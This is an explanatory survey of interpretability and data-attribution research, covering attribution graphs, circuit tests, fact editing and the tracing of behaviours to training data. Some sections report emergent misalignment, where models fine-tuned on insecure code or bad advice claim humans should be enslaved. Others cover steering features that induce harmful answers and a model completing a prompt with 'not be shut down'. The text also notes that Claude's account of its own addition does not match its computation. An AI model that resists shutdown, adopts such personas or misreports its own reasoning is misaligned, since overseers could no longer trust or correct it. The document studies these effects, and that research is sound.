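Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer updates the list by adding to those numbers. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each list separately.

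### Copying values between runs

Activation patching, which van Dort and Heuss used to study citations, copies internal values from one run of a model into another. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the corrupted run uses a version without the information the model needs to answer. The patched run repeats one of these with one component set to the value it had in the other.

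Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. When the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.1%. They then leave the noise in place but restore the original MLP values for one token in ten neighbouring layers, and repeat this for other tokens and layers. The effect of each patch is the share of the lost probability that it brings back:

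effect = (*p*patched − *p*corrupted) / (*p*clean − *p*corrupted).

For example, if a patch raised the probability to 50%, its effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54. This would suggest that those layers carry much of the information about where the Space Needle is.

Restoring a component's clean value in the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the answer back, and putting its corrupted value into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results if two components carry the same information, because either may be sufficient while neither is necessary. The results can also depend on how the researchers corrupt the input.

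### From neurons to an attribution graph

Patching whole layers helps locate information but reveals little about what the information is. Researchers can study a smaller unit, the neuron, which is a single number inside an MLP, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Guide Labs built Steerling-8B so that its last step adds up named concepts, but in an ordinary model researchers have to find the concepts after training.

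Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic does this:

1. **Find features.** The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Its units are called features. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of active features, so only a few are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. To label a feature, the researchers read texts that activate it.
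2. **Trace their effects.** For a single prompt, they replace the MLPs with the features and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is the activity of the earlier feature times the weight of the connection between them. The result is an attribution graph, which links the input tokens to the output through the features.
3. **Simplify the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software removes the less influential features, which typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.
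4. **Intervene.** They go back to the original model, suppress or activate a group of features, and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes a replacement model, in which features stand in for the MLPs, and the original model may work differently.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

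A source trace would probably lead to pages that name Austin as the capital of Texas, and perhaps to others that place Dallas in Texas. These pages support the answer whichever way the model reached it. Even a page with the complete sentence wouldn't show how the model reached the answer, because a model trained on that page could still work it out in two steps. Retraining would be more informative. If a model trained without any text linking Dallas to Austin still answered correctly, it would probably be combining two facts. But it would be a different model, and the original might have relied on a memorised link because one was available.

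In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-promoting features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-promoting features instead, the model completed the sentence with words that weren't capitals.

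In the most informative test, the researchers swapped the model's Texas features for California ones. They found the California features by replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt. Then, on the original prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Similar swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes required stronger activation.

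Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does reason in two steps, alongside the shortcut. The swap shows that the answer depends on the Texas features, but not how much the shortcut contributes without the intervention.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found a similar circuit in another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons, without training a transcoder. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as getting from the city to its state, and manipulating them changed the answer. The two steps are therefore unlikely to be just an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder, although a result for Llama can't confirm how Claude works.

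### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main routes. The first estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The second uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to features for sums ending in 5. Claude answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

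When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They also computed a graph for the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which is a different process from learning to add.

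Ameisen and colleagues tested the two routes by suppressing features. Suppressing a last-digit feature for either number weakened the whole last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact. When they suppressed the feature for the 6, the model answered 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. Suppressing the feature for the 9 should likewise have given a number ending in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers. The results support the separation of the two routes better than they support any simple rule for predicting the last digit.

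The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

A source trace for 36 + 59 would probably lead to worked sums and addition tables. Like the match Ai2 found in OLMo's data, these wouldn't show whether the model recalled the answer or calculated it. The interventions are evidence against simple recall, because if the model had stored "95" as a single answer, we wouldn't expect its last digit to change separately. But the calculation uses a memorised table for single digits, so the answer depends on both memory and calculation.

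A search for text that matches Claude's explanation would do worse. It would find many textbook pages about carrying the 1, and Claude may well have learned to give the explanation from pages like these. The pages would confirm that the explanation describes a correct way to add, but they would also make a false account of Claude's own calculation look well sourced.

### How much the graphs capture

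The Dallas and addition cases are successes that the researchers selected. Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method, subjectively estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One problem is that the replacement model does not always predict the same token as the original. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with features, its most likely next token stayed the same for only 50% of test prompts, though they had deliberately excluded easy cases in which the model was more than 80% confident. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

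The researchers therefore add the missing part of each value back into the graph as an "error node". This guarantees that the output matches the original exactly, but an error node has no inputs and no interpretation. In one case, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

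A closer test of the graph is to change the original model and check whether the graph predicts the effects. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second feature actually changed when the first was suppressed. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement model and the original pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). But the discrepancies grew from layer to layer, so the graph is less reliable for long chains than for single links.

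The transcoder can also make a chain look shorter than it is. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version that treats each layer separately produced a graph with seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version moved them all into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits an interaction shown in the longer one, where Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If this interaction also occurs in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents the model.

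The interventions also have weaknesses. The researchers usually change several features at once, try different ranges of layers, and report the range with the largest effect. Within that range, they hold the model's values fixed in a way that guarantees some of the predicted effects. The procedure doesn't guarantee changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento", so Lindsey and colleagues give those changes the most weight.

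Finally, people have to interpret the features. The researchers first thought the feature for 6 + 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", because of the numbers that followed its activations in the texts they read. They noticed the mistake because they could check the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such check exists for a feature that seems to represent, say, refusal. Features can also be too specific. Claude completed twelve different prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active in all twelve. The researchers therefore group features by hand, which adds another subjective step.

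### Attention and copied answers

The graphs also leave out why attention heads attend to particular tokens, since the method records only the information the heads carry from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the heads attended to that token.

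*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) explains how two attention heads in small transformers can complete a repeated phrase such as "Aunt Sally". The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also contains a record that "Aunt" came before it. When "Aunt" appears again, the second head, called an induction head, attends to the position with that record and copies the token there.

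The same gap appears in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model output "B" because an earlier feature had marked B as the correct answer, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

This limitation is especially serious for retrieved documents. If a model copies a name from page A rather than page B, attention heads bring the name to the answer. The original graphs could show that the name came from page A, but not why the heads selected that page.

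Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) has since explained attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features and added them to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that traces why each attention head attends where it does. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, added a tool from the OpenMOSS group that includes attention in its graphs. A sensible next step would be to apply such methods to answers that cite documents.

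### Testing whether a circuit is enough

A circuit can be tested as a whole as well as link by link. Arora and colleagues did this with sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". Let *m* be the difference between the model's scores for the two words. The researchers keep the neurons in the circuit and set all the others to their average values. They then calculate

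faithfulness = (*m*circuit − *m*none) / (*m*full − *m*none),

where *m*full is the result for the intact model and *m*none is the result when every neuron has its average value. If the difference is 5 for the intact model, 0 with every neuron averaged and 4.5 for the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. They also do the reverse, averaging only the neurons in the circuit. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the same formula should then give a result close to 0.

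For Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. This challenges the common belief that circuits made of neurons must be much larger than those made of learned features. Using neurons would also make circuit tracing take less work, since nobody would need to train a transcoder for each model. But choosing between "is" and "are" is a simple task, and most behaviours are harder to isolate. Barez and colleagues write that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that the components left out may handle unusual inputs.

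Scores also depend on how strictly researchers define the circuit. In many studies, they keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those their search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower. A circuit that appears to reproduce the model's behaviour may therefore get much of its accuracy from connections that aren't part of the explanation.

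In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often report selected examples, leave out failures and don't compare their methods with simple alternatives such as random activations. They propose judging a method by five standards:

- how well its scores match the effects of interventions
- how much of the behaviour it explains
- whether its results survive changes such as rewording the prompt
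- whether the components it finds are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether people can understand and use the explanation

Some of the manual work is becoming automatic. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group features by what activates them and what they affect, then use language models to describe the groups and score the descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found groups responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets the model to give harmful advice) and could steer the model with them. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have also worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend Anthropic's method.

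### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

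The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in 536 ways, all consistent with the neurons' activity. This gives more than 45,000 explanations for one very simple behaviour.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested the matches causally by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways. So interventions can rule out many explanations and still leave more than one.

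The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, which gives some hope for language models because they learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

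They also consider the reply that an explanation only needs to predict and control behaviour. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The reply is good for some purposes, since someone who only wants to know what happens when California replaces Texas can use any account that correctly predicts "Sacramento". But someone who claims that the model worked out its answer rather than recalling it is making a claim about which process took place, and needs tests on which the two processes would give different results.

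There may also be fewer mechanisms than circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a sequence, for instance by writing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied how common the tokens were and ran each search three times.

The circuits for copying common and rare tokens looked different, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the model used different computations to copy them. Connections found only for one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the search had picked different parts of a redundant network.

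To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six models that used separate components for the two rules, the tests found different mechanisms.

Researchers can also mistake several mechanisms for one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found for one version of a task often work poorly on another. A single circuit for "addition" or "recalling capitals" could therefore blend several mechanisms. The paper suggests grouping examples by how the model processes them before searching for a circuit in each group.

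### Finding a fact and changing it

An older result shows that a successful intervention can mislead. In 2022, researchers used activation patching to locate facts in language models, then developed ROME, which edits the weights of an MLP to replace a fact with a false one. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that patching had found where the model stored its facts.

Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For each fact, they measured how strongly patching pointed to each layer and how well ROME changed the fact when editing that layer. If patching finds the best place to edit, the two should rise together. In most layers, the correlation was close to zero, and in layer 6, ROME's usual target, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching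 results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average success was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer the researchers tested except the last. They also tried other versions of the editing task. In the version most similar to patching, the patching results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

This means a successful edit is poor evidence about where the model stored the original fact, because an edit somewhere else might have worked just as well. Patching may still have located the facts correctly. It shows which internal values carry a fact during one run, while editing changes weights, and a change in one layer can override information from another.

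The same caution applies to attribution graphs. They start from the model's own activity, which gives them an advantage over citations and text matches, but they are still hypotheses until someone tests them by intervening on the model. The interventions need controls, such as making the same change to other features. The Dallas experiment is convincing largely because its results were specific. Suppressing different features changed different parts of the answer, and inserting California features made the model answer with that state's capital.

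### The same mechanism from different data

Even a complete and correct description of a circuit wouldn't show how the model acquired it. The model that learned the mean of 1, 2 and 6 ended up with a single weight of 3, and it would have learned the same weight from 3, 3 and 3. Inspecting the finished model or intervening on it therefore couldn't reveal which numbers it had learned from. Similarly, the feature for 6 + 9 helps explain why Claude's answer ends in 5, but it doesn't show whether Claude learned the feature from school worksheets, astronomical tables or the publication dates of journals.

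## Connecting training data to internal mechanisms

Influence functions can score training examples by their effect on an internal component instead of on an answer. Applying them to Claude's feature for 6 + 9 might show whether the feature came from worksheets or from journal dates. Researchers have begun to do this for simpler components in smaller models.

### Influence on a component

The influence formula normally estimates a change in the loss on a query, but it works for any quantity that varies smoothly with the model's weights. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use a probe *f* that measures how well a component does its job. They also consider only the component's own weights, θ*c*. The influence of a training example *z* is then

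I(*z*, *f*) = −∇*f*(θ*c*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ*c*),

where the gradients and the Hessian cover only θ*c*. A positive score means that more weight on *z* would strengthen the component. Leaving out the other weights saves computation, but the score then misses any effect that *z* has on the component by changing the parts of the model that feed into it.

The researchers mainly studied induction heads, the attention heads that complete repeated phrases such as "Aunt Sally". To test a head, they gave the model blocks of random tokens, each block repeated several times, and measured how much the head's output added to the score of the correct next token. Because the tokens were random, knowledge of language couldn't help the model predict them.

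### Removing and repeating influential text

Chen and colleagues trained four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. Induction heads develop quite suddenly, so the researchers scored only the text from the period when they formed. For the smallest model, that was about a million samples from 1,000 training steps. They then retrained the models, either skipping the updates from the highest-scoring samples, at most about a tenth of the total, or inserting extra copies of them. They kept the random seed and the order of the data the same.

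Skipping the samples weakened or delayed the induction heads, and repeating the samples made the heads develop faster. Skipping or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The experiment also worked for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX, program code, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense, because a head that copies repeated sequences reduces the loss most on text full of them. In this case, the strange documents near the top of the ranking were a real finding. To check whether repetition alone explained the effect, the researchers added other samples from similar sources with similar repeated word sequences. The samples with high influence scores still worked better.

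They then had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 samples and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16%. Patterns from the smallest model's samples helped the largest model more than patterns from its own (9.8% against 2.6%), which suggests that the structure of the text matters more than which samples a model saw.

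The influential samples help explain why a head developed when it did rather than later, but not why the model has one at all, which seems to depend on the training data as a whole. Models trained without these samples eventually reached similar induction scores, and the scores still rose noticeably when the researchers skipped a random 95% of the samples in the period. The paper's claim that the influential samples are necessary for the heads to develop is therefore too strong.

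An earlier experiment on image classifiers also suggested that a learned concept draws on many training examples. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, removed the 10,000 images with the highest scores for a concept and retrained the network. The concept still appeared in the same place in the network.

Chen and colleagues also computed scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but retraining these models would have taken too much computation. The evidence from retraining therefore comes only from very small models.

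### Whether the heads caused the better use of context

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to predict later ones. Chen and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia text as

ICL score = (loss on the 500th token) − (average loss on the first 50 tokens).

A more negative score means the model benefits more from a long context. In-context learning improved when the researchers strengthened the induction heads by changing the training data, and got worse when they weakened the heads. They describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

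The experiment shows that the choice of data affected both the heads and in-context learning, but not that the heads caused in-context learning to improve. On Woodward's account, an intervention on a cause must affect the result only through that cause. Adding XML files and repetitive lists doesn't meet this condition, because the same text could teach the model other ways to use its context. The heads and in-context learning would then improve together even if neither depended on the other. The researchers acknowledge this possible confounder.

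One could test this by training a model on the extra text while keeping its induction heads switched off. If in-context learning improved anyway, the heads would not explain the improvement. Some evidence suggests they are at least part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Crosbie and Shutova, who disabled induction heads in finished models and found that the models became worse at learning from a few examples in the prompt. Because that intervention acts on the heads themselves, it is better evidence that they contribute to in-context learning than changing the training data is.

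### Training examples and the decision to refuse

For many behaviours, nobody has found a component as well understood as an induction head. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, therefore build a simple model of the behaviour and calculate how training examples would change it. They studied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request. The method has three steps:

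1. Choose 75 of the model's features that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Fit a weighted sum of their activity, *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₇₅*x*₇₅, to predict the log probability that the reply starts with "I can't".
2. Train the model for one step on a single example. Measure how this changes the features' activity and the probability of refusal.
3. Calculate how much each weight *w* in the formula would change as a result.

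One training example was a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. Training on it strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as one would expect. It also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for questions about religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link for requests about copyright. A single influence score for the example would not show these side effects.

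But the results describe the formula, which predicts refusals rather poorly. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its margin over guessing was larger on an evenly balanced set of harmful prompts (63.9% against 50%). Some of its weights can also be misleading. In five of six experiments, the feature with the largest weight in favour of refusal tended to be active when the model complied. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the way the regression balances the features against one another.

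The researchers tested whether the method could improve a set of 200 training examples. After fine-tuning on all 200, the model responded appropriately to 79.5% of 200 test prompts. Removing the examples that the method flagged automatically raised this to 80%, and removing those that a person confirmed as problematic raised it to 84%. The larger gain is nine replies from one training run, and the researchers didn't compare it with removing random examples, so it is weak evidence for the method. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 85%, although it refused fewer harmful requests.

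### Predicting how subsets shift a model

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity to estimate how much documents influence an output. It draws many overlapping subsets of the training data and, for each one, learns a small adjustment that turns the model's internal values into changes in its output. The adjustment should make the subset's texts more probable without changing the model's predictions for other texts, roughly as extra training on the subset would.

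For a new query, they apply each adjustment in turn and record how much the loss falls. If *y*ₖ is the fall for subset *k*, they look for document scores *w*ᵢ such that

*y*ₖ ≈ the sum of *w*ᵢ over the documents in subset *k*.

Documents far outnumber subsets, so many sets of scores would fit. Like ContextCite, STRIDE favours solutions in which most scores are zero.

Dagli and colleagues compared the scores with the results of training models on different subsets of the data. For models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights, STRIDE achieved linear datamodeling scores of 0.16 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. It did better than the other methods they tested, including a search by embeddings, which scored 0.10 to 0.13, but it still predicted the effects of changing the data only weakly. STRIDE took about 10 hours on the largest model, compared with an estimated 116 for the strongest competitor.

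The paper says STRIDE has strong causal grounding because it fits the adjustments to the results of actual retraining, but its description of the method says that learning them requires no retrained models. STRIDE learns them from the subsets' texts, so the tests have to establish whether they match retraining. STRIDE also assumes that the effects of documents are additive, which is false when documents repeat each other.

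One result shows how hard the scores are to interpret. OLMo-2-7B continued the words "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with "not be shut down". The highest-scoring document advised government contractors on what to do during a US government shutdown. It may have influenced the wording, or the score may reflect little more than the overlap between "shut down" and "shutdown". The adjustments pass through the model's internal values, but they don't show the steps that would lead from a document about contractors to this answer.

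### Harmful answers from insecure code

In studies of emergent misalignment, researchers know from the start which data caused the behaviour. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on code with security flaws made it produce harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. These answers sometimes included malicious advice or claims that humans should be enslaved.

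According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. These comparisons involved retraining on whole datasets, so they are good evidence that the insecure code caused the change. The educational version also suggests that flawed code does not harm the model's other behaviour when the context gives a legitimate reason for it.

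But knowing the source doesn't explain the most puzzling part, which is why a model trained on this code would generate text saying that humans should be enslaved when none of the code contains that claim.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They call the feature that most effectively pushed the original model towards harmful answers the "toxic persona". In the pre-training data, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests that the model had learned to represent such characters before fine-tuning, and that training on insecure code made it more likely to write like one.

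Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. They trained one copy of each on good advice and another on subtly harmful advice, then looked for features that were more active in the second copy. They selected about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions of the features. To test a feature, they added its direction, *d*, to the internal values *h* of the well-behaved copy:

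*h*′ = *h* + α*d*,

where α sets the strength. The table gives the share of answers that were coherent but harmful. For the last column, the researchers used the best single feature and kept incoherent answers to at most 10%.

| Model | Trained on good medical advice | Trained on bad medical advice | Well-behaved copy with one feature turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 35.0% | 62.1% |
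| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 20.7% | 16.3% |

Only about a fifth of the selected features had such an effect. But Vetter and colleagues also tested 50 random features from the same pool in three of the models, and amplifying these led to harmful answers only 0.06% to 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. The results therefore depend on which feature one amplifies.

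Interventions could also reduce harmful answers. Turning up a feature for the assistant's role in the badly trained Llama model lowered them from about 22.9% to 1.7%. However, the features that best produced harmful answers in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove them, and features that shifted more during fine-tuning weren't more effective. As with edits to facts, producing a behaviour through one feature doesn't prove that fine-tuning produced it the same way.

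### From the persona back to the data

A persona vector represents a character trait as a direction in the model's internal values. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers start with a description of the trait, for example "evil". They collect the model's internal values when it displays the trait and when it doesn't, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. They can add the resulting vector to strengthen the trait, subtract it to weaken the trait, or use it to monitor the model before it writes anything.

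The vector can also help find the training examples responsible for a trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the query loss in the influence formula with this vector. An example then gets a high score if training on it would shift the model's activations further in the "evil" direction. The paper compares this method with ordinary influence functions and two shortcuts. The times are for scoring 1,000 examples and, for the two slower methods, exclude inverting the Hessian.

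| Method | What it estimates or measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect of the example on a particular answer | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | Effect of the example on the trait vector's activity | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | How much more the example's response activates the vector than the model's own response would | 142 s |
| Vector filter | How much the example activates the vector | 57 s |

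Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful or wrong. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. All the methods could reduce the trait, and Concept Influence did best on every dataset. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples sometimes made a model more evil than training on everything. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil rating of about 1 out of 100, and training on the selected examples gave roughly ten times that.

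The shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the test questions. They did worse on mathematics problems with mistakes in them, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. The filter recognises text that expresses a trait such as evil, and a wrong sum doesn't express it. This makes the filter closer to a similarity search than to a measure of influence, which would estimate the effect of training on an example.

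Even so, the vector filter did best on a set of real conversations. Training on all of them raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. A developer may need nothing more than this for choosing data. But someone has to decide which trait to look for before using any of these vector methods.

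### Whether the villain came from the web

Vetter and colleagues also asked which documents models could have learned the persona features from. They searched a million web pages from an open dataset for those that activated the features most. Many of the pages they found described villains, domination or abuse. The models plausibly learned the features from pages like these.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on such pages, cleaned up and paired with suitable questions. The highest rate of coherent but harmful answers was 4.6%, and in that case another 32% of answers were incoherent. They then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training Gemma 3 on these produced 10.4% harmful answers, with less than 10% incoherent. Training on questions and answers based on random pages produced 4.0% harmful answers.

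So both the topic of the pages and the way the text was written mattered. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of other properties of text written by language models. It also doesn't show whether the original pages created the features, because fine-tuning a finished model on a page about a villain differs from training a model that has never seen one. The models' training data isn't public, so the pages may not have been in it. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their search is correlational and say that the direct test would be to add or remove such documents during the original training.

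### A general persona or ordinary generalisation?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that harmful behaviour from fine-tuning spreads mainly to questions that the model represents similarly to its training data. They dispute that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona.

To test this, they recorded the internal values of the original model for each question and measured their distance from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and rated its answers. The closer a question was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil rating was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so the nearby questions weren't already more likely to provoke evil answers. The correlations are for averages over groups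 of up to 20 questions, at the layer where the method worked best, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate.

Format also affected the rate of harmful answers, which fell by 52.5% on average when the researchers rewrote harmful advice as code or insecure code as advice.

Earlier research found that models trained on different harmful datasets shared nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice (an average cosine similarity of 0.77), but found no similarity between medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction lowered harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3%. This is strong evidence that no single direction explains every case.

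Li and colleagues' comparison with personas is less convincing. They told models to act evil and found no relationship, on average, between the distance of a question and how evil the answer was. But the models differed widely. The correlation was −0.66 for one, similar to the correlation after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for another.

The two accounts are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. A question that resembles the training data might activate a persona feature more strongly than one that doesn't. Li and colleagues' results would then help predict when the model gives harmful answers, and the persona features would help explain how it produces them. Their results do rule out a model that becomes equally evil in all contexts.

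Attempts to prevent the trait from forming also suggest that a model can develop it in more than one way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites two methods that penalised a model during training for using the relevant features or directions. In one, the model developed the trait despite the penalty during a second pass through the data. In the other, it came to represent the trait along different directions. The paper reports that blocking the directions completely remained effective through a second pass.

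### The case for a single theory

Several of these methods combine tools that different groups of researchers developed separately. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that there should be more of this. They say that methods for scoring inputs, training data and internal components differ mainly in perspective, because all three rely on the same techniques:

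| Technique | Applied to the input | Applied to training data | Applied to components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change something and observe the result | Cover part of an image | Retrain without an example | Activation patching |
| Use gradients | Sensitivity to each input | Influence functions | Gradient estimates of patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

All three also have methods based on Shapley values. The three fields share problems too, such as heavy computation and results that vary with the random seed, so a solution in one may work in another. Zhang and colleagues point out gaps that researchers could fill by borrowing from another field. For example, they found no Hessian-based methods for components. Mechanistic data attribution combines fields in the way they recommend. It applies an influence function to an attention head, and it produced a result about repetitive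 text that neither field had reached alone.

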